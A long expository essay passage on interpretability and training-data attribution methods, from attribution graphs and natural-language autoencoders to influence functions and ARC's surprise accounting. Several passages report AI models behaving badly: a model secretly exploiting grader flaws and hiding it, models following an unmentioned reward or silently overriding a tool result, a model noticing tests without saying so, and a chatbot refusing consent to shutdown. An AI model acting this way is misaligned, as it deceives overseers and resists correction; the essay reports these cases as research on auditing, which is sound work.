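Even a correct account might be too strange for anyone to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that this won't happen, and call the conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time and good explanations, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no explanation could convey to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for it or make its terms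 precise. Experience so far can't show whether it is true, because researchers who fail to understand a network may only lack the right tools.

### Finding the parts

Before researchers can propose an algorithm, they need to know what the parts of the network represent. *GAN Dissection* (Bau et al., 2018) found single units in generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, that were active where the picture showed trees or doors. Turning off the tree units removed trees from the generated scenes. Turning on the door units could add a door to a building but rarely put one in the sky.

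In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h, the list of activations at one point in the model, as a sum of a few items from a long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are fixed directions, b is a constant, and the f's are strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Researchers call each direction a feature, which here means something inside the network, not part of the input. Training rewards a sum that is close to h and has few active features.

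The features come without names, so a person or another model looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "Texas". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label may work well on one set of texts but fail on others. The method for finding features also assumes that the network stores its concepts as directions and uses only a few at a time, so it may miss anything stored differently.

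An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one from a replacement model, in which features stand in for the blocks of units that process information at each position in the text. For a given prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement's output exactly matches the original's. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is then

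Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection. The links into a feature add up to its total input. A program then removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found links from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin", along with a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the two-step route, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

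Tests like this are necessary because the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model matched the original's top token on only 50% of test prompts. The corrections guarantee the same output on the prompt being studied, but the mechanisms may still differ. The graph also doesn't explain the model's attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, so it can show that information moved but not why.

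### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model represented possible rhymes before it wrote the second line, rather than only when it reached the end.

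Several interventions supported the idea that the model used these features to plan. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", the probability of the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, by activating features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the wording that led up to it, so a word represented at one point helps explain the stretch of text that follows.

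In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can write towards a word represented in advance, but it doesn't show how often the model does so on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model didn't plan or the replacement model lacked the relevant features.

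"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. That share is the researchers' rough estimate, and the published examples are selected successes. Even in those, the researchers think they found only a small part of the mechanism.

Other models don't all use the same mechanism. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, studied couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. For the other models, a researcher who used only the probe would have mistaken available information for a plan the model was using.

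*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same internal representation helps to cause both the planned word and the earlier text that makes it fit. If a model plans to write "accountant", the plan should also make it write "an" instead of "a". The rabbit couplet meets this standard because the plan influenced "like" as well as "rabbit". The study also found that models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead, so the couplet is better evidence of what a model can do than of how models usually write verse.

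### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that someone still has to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. Two newer tools produce ordinary sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations in its prompt and answers questions about them, such as "What language is this text in?" *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know from the original text. The question can suggest an answer, so a plausible reply may be a guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that simple rewording shifted the scores of their own oracles by about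 10% in either direction.

A natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, needs no question. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a short text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

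where R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the quality as one minus this loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Before this training, both models learn from summaries written by Claude. In early experiments without that step, some of the texts degenerated into nonsense even as the reconstructions improved.

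The tool has suggested causes that nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, and in one case before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

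In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active as the model read the problem, and that it outweighed a feature for the tool's result.

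Researchers can also intervene on the model by editing a description. They give the original and edited texts to the reconstructor and add the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. When researchers replaced the rabbit in the descriptions of the carrot couplet with a mouse, and changed related words too, Opus 4.6 ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

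A second experiment avoided the possibility that the edit simply made one word more likely. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit named no number, so the result suggests that it changed something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

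The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so in its text. They examined 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were counted. In seven of those 10, the model's text never mentioned a test. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic and rose when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test". The measure is useful for comparing conditions, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigned a 20% probability to being tested.

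A harder trial used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic grader and to hide that it did so. An AI investigator with the autoencoder could identify this hidden aim without seeing the training data. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim behind them. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the investigator.

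The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They had no such check for claims about the model's processing, which an explanation needs.

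In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and improved results by using activations from several layers and positions. They also found that long training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks, even though all their measures improved at first. This can happen because training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a text can help with that without being useful to an investigator.

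*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the method identifies activations without explaining them. This is right on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because a description that mentions Russian may correctly report what an activation represents but leaves out how the network computed it and what effect it had. The descriptions are best used as hypotheses to test with an intervention or an attribution graph, as in the case of the rigged tool.

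### From one token to a long answer

An attribution graph explains one target token. The graph for "rabbit" takes "His hunger was like a starving" as given, and Lindsey and colleagues had to build another graph to explain "like". If a model rejects a job candidate, a graph for the final "no" might show that the network drew on the word "overqualified" a few lines earlier, but it wouldn't explain why the model wrote "overqualified". A 300-token answer would need 300 graphs, and each graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links even after the program simplifies it.

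Joining the graphs would still leave out the random draws, so the candidate wouldn't know whether most runs lead to a rejection by the same route. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes early work on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find features of a whole conversation turn. Such features could make a long answer easier to describe, but they wouldn't replace the missing steps.

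A more practical approach is to find the few places where the outcome changes and study the mechanism there. An investigator can restart the model from each sentence, as Macar and colleagues did, to find the remark after which rejections become more common. The investigator can then build a graph for a key word in that remark, suppress the features that seem responsible, and generate the rest of the answer many times. Lindsey and colleagues did this on a small scale when they sampled the second line of the couplet 500 times after each intervention. If suppressing a feature for seniority lowered the rejection rate from 54% to 30%, the investigator would have found an internal cause of the decision, but the remaining 30% would still need an explanation.

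## Explaining an output by how the model was trained

Suppose an investigator finds that a feature for seniority drives many of a hiring model's rejections. The company may then want to know why the model has that feature. Studying its activations can't explain this, because the feature came from training. Other questions about training include whether a model copied a passage and how it can draw a picture that nobody has drawn before.

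### Influence functions

One way to trace an output to its origins is to ask what the model would have done if its training data had not included a particular text. Retraining the model without the text would answer this, but doing so for every text would take too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer from the finished model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the technique up to language models with as many as 52 billion weights.

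Suppose training has found the weights θ with the lowest average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on N examples. If we add an example z, the best weights shift a little. The effect on any quantity f, such as the log-probability of an answer, is roughly 1/N times

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term is the gradient of the loss on z, which gives the direction in which training on z moves the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, so its inverse reduces the shift in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The first term converts the shift in the weights into a change in f. Reversing the sign gives the effect of removing z.

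The simplest case is a model with one weight, which learns the average of 99 numbers by minimising half the squared error, so H is 1. If the average is 50 and we add 150 to the training data, the formula predicts that the weight will increase by 100/99, or about 1.01, while the true increase is exactly 1.

For 52 billion weights, H would have more than 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's table with two much smaller ones. They included only some of the weights in each layer and searched only a fraction of the training text.

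A more basic problem is that the formula assumes training reached a single best set of weights. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The calculation therefore estimates how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it slightly to do better on z while penalising changes to its weights and its other predictions. This can differ from the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit, so a text that helped to form one early in training might get almost no credit.

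In one test, a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts shared words like "continue" and "existing" but were about unrelated subjects. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues took results like this as a sign that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. They also found that influence was usually spread over many texts, so the science-fiction scene is at most a small part of the explanation.

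### Retraining without the named texts

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested the method in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that it did poorly in most settings, partly because a change in the weights doesn't always change the model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data.

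Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, identified repetition in the training data as one cause of attribution errors. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, so that only the documents stating a fact could have taught it. When each fact appeared in one document, an attribution method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Real training data repeats most facts many times, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

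The methods fail because the gradients they use are small for tokens the model predicts confidently. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Once a model has learned a fact, it assigns a high probability to the word that states it. At p = 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the most relevant word in the document contributes little, and averaging over the whole document reduces its contribution further. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. In one setting, this raised the share of correct documents that a simple method found from 1% to 100%.

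They then removed the top-ranked documents from an existing collection of facts, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. Using log-odds increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is better evidence than the search for invented facts, where BM25, a word-matching search, also did well. BM25 does not use the model, so it would return the same documents even if the model had failed to learn the fact.

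Retraining tests are still small. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes retraining models from scratch without the 20 to 100 training samples that its method ranked highest. The generated text was less probable after this removal than after removing the samples that rival methods chose, but the test covered only four texts. The effect of a single example is harder to test because chance differences between training runs can easily hide it. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to check the effects of removing just 50 examples from the training data of GPT-2 small.

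### When no single picture makes a difference

In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) start from a method that makes the model unlearn a generated image, then ranks the training images by how much worse the model reconstructs them. This takes two hours per generated image with 100,000 training images, so they trained a faster system to imitate the rankings. They tested the rankings by removing the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images and retraining from scratch. This test was impractical for Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator, so there they only checked whether the fast system predicted the slow method's rankings.

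Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, removed much less training data at a time, either one image or all the images of one person or by one artist. They built generators that average the predictions of many smaller models, each trained on part of the data. Dropping every smaller model trained on an artist's work removes that artist's influence without retraining. They then regenerated the picture from the same starting noise and recorded the largest change that any single removal could cause.

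This change shrank as the training set grew from 256 to 162,770 images. In a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the painter of the most similar training image changed the output considerably. In one trained on 50,000 artworks, the most similar image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's work left the output almost the same. A check with 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, retrained on small sets of handwritten digits, showed the same decline.

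Dai and Gifford conclude that finding the image, person or artist responsible for an output is "practically impossible" with today's generators. Their conclusion extrapolates well beyond their data, since commercial models train on up to a billion images, but the trend makes it plausible for most outputs. They accept that large models still occasionally produce near-copies.

Their result is compatible with the removal tests of Wang and colleagues. If a generator learns what a snowy hill looks like from each of 500 paintings, it can still produce the hill without any one of them but perhaps not without all 500, so the paintings explain the hill only as a group.

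### Errors that follow from the training task

An explanation can also set individual texts aside and start from what training rewarded. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict Internet text should do better when the task, the correct answer or the input is common in such text. They expected this even for mechanical tasks, where it shouldn't matter how common the text is. The letter-counting result from earlier, with GPT-4 far better at 30 than at 29, comes from this work. GPT-4's accuracy on other tasks was:

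| What varied | Task | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into a common or rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The correct answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The correct answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in a cipher | 21% | 11% |

The errors fit the theory. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when the cipher shifted each letter by 13 places. That shift is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. When the shift was 12, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is a fluent, high-probability English sentence that has almost nothing to do with the input.

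McCoy and colleagues derived the predictions from the training task, and anyone can test them without access to the network. But the predictions describe tendencies across prompts. They don't explain why one particular decoding failed or what steps the network took, and they leave out the later stages of training, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge.

Those later stages have become more important. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, did much better on many of the tests but showed the same patterns. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with it. That experiment didn't compare common answers with rare ones,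 so it doesn't test the theory. But accuracy of 99.3% leaves hardly any errors to explain, so a fair test on current models would need harder tasks.

### How an image generator draws something new

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training pictures, and a model that did this perfectly could produce nothing else. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with this puzzle. Given a noisy picture x, the best possible guess at the original is a weighted average of all the training pictures yᵢ, with weights

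wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − s·yᵢ‖² / 2v)

Here s is how much the noising process has shrunk the pictures and v is how much noise it has added. Suppose x is at a squared distance of 4 from one shrunken training picture and 6 from another. The nearer picture gets 73% of the weight when v is 1, and 99.995% when v has fallen to 0.1. Each step also moves x towards the nearer picture, which increases that picture's weight, so the process ends at an exact copy of one training picture.

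Real models draw new pictures, so something must prevent them from learning this ideal rule. Kamb and Ganguli point to two constraints in convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over the whole picture. The first is locality, which means the network adjusts each pixel using only a small window around it. The second is equivariance, which means the network applies the same rule everywhere and has no direct information about where a pixel is in the picture.

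They then derived the best guess that a network can make under both constraints. The formula keeps its form but now applies to each pixel separately. It compares the window around the pixel with every patch of that size, from any position in any training picture, and moves the pixel towards a weighted average of the patches' central pixels. The process still settles on training material, but the result is a mosaic, in which distant parts can match patches from different training pictures.

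If the training set contains only two pictures, one all black and one all white, the ideal rule can produce only those two. With three-by-three-pixel windows, the constrained rule can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

Most networks surround the picture with zeros, which provide information about the position of pixels near an edge, and the theory accounts for this. The window also shrinks as the noise disappears. Kamb and Ganguli had to calibrate its size at each stage to the trained network, so the theory needs some information from the model it explains.

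To test it, they gave the theory and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They used two convolutional designs, ResNet and U-Net, and four collections of small pictures: digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. The median r², where 1 would be a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96. (For the everyday objects, the paper's summary gives 0.95 but its detailed results give 0.90.)

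The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each region becomes a leg or not without information about how many legs are elsewhere. The same explanation may apply to a sixth finger on a generated hand.

This theory is probably the best existing example of a satisfactory explanation of a generator. It predicts individual pictures, including faulty ones, and shows how they would change if the training pictures, the window or the starting noise were different. Because the theory takes the noise as an input, its predictions involve no further random draw.

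But the theory matches the network's outputs, not the steps that produce them. The theory searches a complete list of training patches, while the trained network has only its weights, so it must get similar results by other steps. Kamb and Ganguli call the theory "completely mechanistically interpretable", which is true of their formula but not of the network. In Marr's terms, they have explained what the network computes without giving its algorithm.

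The cause of the small window is also open to dispute. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) cites a paper titled *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*. If that title is right, the theory could predict the pictures well and still be wrong about why the window is small.

Many image generators also use attention, which violates the first constraint by letting distant parts of a picture affect one another. Kamb and Ganguli tested their unchanged theory against a public model of this kind on 100 pictures. The theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the rule that only copies training pictures. In the largest group of cases, the model seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic that the theory predicted. The theory doesn't explain how attention does this, though the object is what most people want explained.

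### Explaining an output as memorised

Sometimes the right explanation of an output is that the model memorised it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes memorisation as a property of the output distribution, in which the model gives one sequence from its training data a far higher probability than any alternative. Most long texts are very improbable, but fifty tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of 61%. Even a fifty-token passage that appears once in 1,000 runs has an average probability of about 0.87 per token, and Lemley and Cooper regard a rate of one in 1,000 as strong evidence of memorisation in their experiments.

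Llama 3.1 70B, a model with published weights, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given a short snippet from the book's opening. The match was 99.2%, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American usage. The same procedure failed with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in the training data. The output named the main character, whom the prompt hadn't mentioned, but otherwise didn't follow the novel's text. The model had learned something from the book but hadn't memorised it, as far as this test could show.

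To explain a passage as memorised, an investigator has to show that it was in the training data and rule out that the prompt supplied it or that the model produced it by chance. Failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, because another prompt or method might succeed. Even when memorisation is established, researchers generally can't say which weights hold the text. They know that repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, but they understand little else about why a model memorises one book and not another.

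Repeating a text in the training data makes the model more likely to memorise it, but makes the resulting output harder to attribute. If the data contains a hundred copies of a book, removing any one copy will probably change nothing. For this reason, Dai and Gifford suggest that deleting duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute.

How much an investigator has to show may depend on the law. In 2025 a German court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a British court held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy inside a model only when the work is easy to extract. By that standard, a judge could decide that a passage that appears once in 1,000 runs is not a copy, even if a scientist would count it as memorised.

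### What the training data leaves open

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same data can produce different models, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. It proposes asking how the data affects the whole range of outputs across training runs. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems whose behaviour affects what they learn from next, such as a model that trains on scores for its own answers. In these systems, removing one example also changes the later ones.

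Networks of different designs can also learn to compute different things from the same data, so the data alone are not enough to predict which rule a network will follow. In Kamb and Ganguli's results for faces, the ResNet's outputs fitted the rule that lets a patch from the middle of one picture appear almost anywhere in another. The U-Net's outputs fitted a rule that keeps every patch in its original position, which produced better-structured faces.

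For the rejected job candidate, attribution might find thousands of web pages about overqualified applicants, each with a tiny influence. This would suggest where the model picked up the idea, but not whether it used the idea on this résumé. Testing that requires intervening on the model. The origin is more useful to the developer, who can correct the training data. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, researchers used its activations to trace the problem to faulty training examples.

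## Measuring an explanation by how much it shortens or predicts

Kamb and Ganguli's theory of image generators is convincing partly because one short formula predicts many different pictures, including the trousers with three legs. Hempel asked only that an explanation lead us to expect the event. Some researchers now also want it to require little effort to state or check. Scoring explanations on both criteria would let them compare two explanations of the same behaviour numerically and use a computer to search for a better one.

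### Proofs as a test of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the length of a proof as their measure of complexity. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to output the largest of K numbers. They then proved a lower bound on each network's accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 90% of all possible inputs". They tested 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Most of each proof is computation, so they measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations. They measured the tightness of each bound by dividing it by the network's true accuracy.

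The longest proof runs the network on every possible input. This would give the exact accuracy but take 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, because each of the four positions can hold any of 64 numbers. The shortest proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. The proofs in between rely on knowing how the network works. Suppose its attention always favours the larger of two numbers, and the network then copies the number it attends to most. A proof could check this for the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers without running all 17 million sequences.

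Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Gross and colleagues also estimated how much understanding each proof used by counting the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof is right about its structure. Proofs that left more to measure tended to be longer. This supports using proofs as a benchmark for interpretability research, an idea Gross discusses in the podcast interview *40* (AXRP, 2025). If researchers understand a mechanism, they should be able to prove something about it with less computation than brute force requires.

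### Why proof is too strict for large networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to predict rare and dangerous behaviour in AI systems, supported this work but doesn't expect proofs to scale. The reason, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might affect one another, including those irrelevant to the behaviour being explained.

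Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points, and 100 irrelevant parts of the network each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. In the worst case they all lower it, by 10 points in total, so a proof can't rule out a mistake. But if the directions are independent and equally likely, the total change has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 point. A mistake would then require the total to fall five standard deviations below its mean, which happens about three times in ten million.

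To use the second calculation in a proof, someone would have to show that the 100 parts don't work together, and it is very hard to prove a lack of structure. ARC instead assumes there is no structure until someone points some out. A heuristic explanation is a best guess under this assumption. For example, we can treat the digits of π as random and predict that a tenth of them are zeros.

Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. In an image classifier, a unit that detects curves may feed a unit in a later layer. To prove what the later unit does, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve" unit that cancels the curve detector's effect. In practice they assume no such unit exists unless somebody finds one.

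ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the network in the proofs paper, estimating the side effects instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds did, but new information can overturn a heuristic explanation's conclusion. If the 100 parts in the example above turn out to share a cause, they could all push the same way.

### Surprise accounting

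ARC scores a heuristic explanation with a method it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An explanation's score has two terms, both measured in bits of surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The first term counts the things in the explanation that happen to be true for no apparent reason. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but we can add them because both are in bits.

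ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves, each a tree of seven AND or OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them. Both halves take the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit always outputs TRUE, although it looks random.

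Without an explanation, we assume that TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Each TRUE output then carries 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits.

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations. Specifying that the final gate is OR rather than AND takes 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits of surprise.

Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair passes through a NOT gate, so the two are always opposite and have a correlation of −1. In later layers, either both have a NOT gate or neither does. Opposite inputs stay opposite if they enter an AND gate in one half and an OR gate in the other. If the two gates are the same type, the correlation disappears on average. If we don't know the types, we should expect the correlation to halve at each of the three layers,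 which leaves −0.125 between the inputs to the final gate. That gate outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE, which has a probability of 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.219. The probability of TRUE therefore rises to 0.78125, and the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits. Describing the pattern takes 15 more bits, one for each of the 15 pairs it covers.

Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs takes 7 bits. Since "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so no surprise remains.

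| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

We can be fairly sure that no explanation has a total surprise below 23 bits, because ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, adding its negation as the bottom half and joining the two with an OR gate. A random circuit of this shape would satisfy all 23 conditions about once in 8 million tries. In general, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

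ARC suggested finding such explanations by gradient descent on the total surprise. This could be difficult. The pattern in the NOT gates, for example, takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08, so a search that kept only clear improvements might drop it and never reach the complete explanation.

### When a lookup table is an explanation

A lookup table for the circuit would list all 256 outputs. It predicts every output perfectly but takes 256 bits to write down, so its total length is no better than having no explanation. For other behaviours, a table may be the best explanation available. Suppose a model can recite 1,000 random seven-digit phone numbers. Each takes log₂(10⁷) ≈ 23 bits to specify, and because the numbers have no pattern, no explanation much shorter than the full list will account for them. If the model instead answers 1,000 addition problems, an account of how it adds should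 be far shorter than a table of the answers. On this view, "it memorised them" is a good explanation when nothing shorter than the full list accounts for the outputs.

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the same accounting to small trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has ten weights, handles lists of two, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its output follows a different simple formula in each of six input regions. ARC checked the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), then which of two coefficients was larger in four of the regions (4 bits). In the other two regions, the coefficients had to be equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per region. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over.

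ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to produce the network. That figure is an estimate, because nobody chose the weights one by one and so there is no exact count. The number of bits assigned to an explanation also depends on which alternatives the analyst treats as equally likely. ARC assigns 1 bit to the final OR gate, but an engineer who knew that such circuits usually end in OR would assign less. Surprise accounting is therefore most reliable for comparing explanations that one analyst has scored by the same rules.

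### The matching sampling principle

For practical purposes, ARC now mostly judges an explanation by whether it helps estimate what a network will do. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count how often a behaviour occurs, which fails for very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if a model's output meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million samples and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in all.

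A million samples will contain each condition only about once, so the estimate is rough. It also assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation must therefore use the network's structure to show that the conditions are independent.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a good enough explanation always exists. Let M be a type of network, θ its weights and π the explanation. The network's output M_θ(c, x) depends on a question c and a random input x. In the hiring example, c could be a résumé, x the sampler's random numbers, and the output 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise. The average output over x is then the rejection rate for that résumé. An estimator G takes the weights, the explanation and the question, and estimates this average. The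 tolerance ε sets how precise the estimate must be.

The principle states that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε:

- G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- G is at least as accurate as sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
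- G is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

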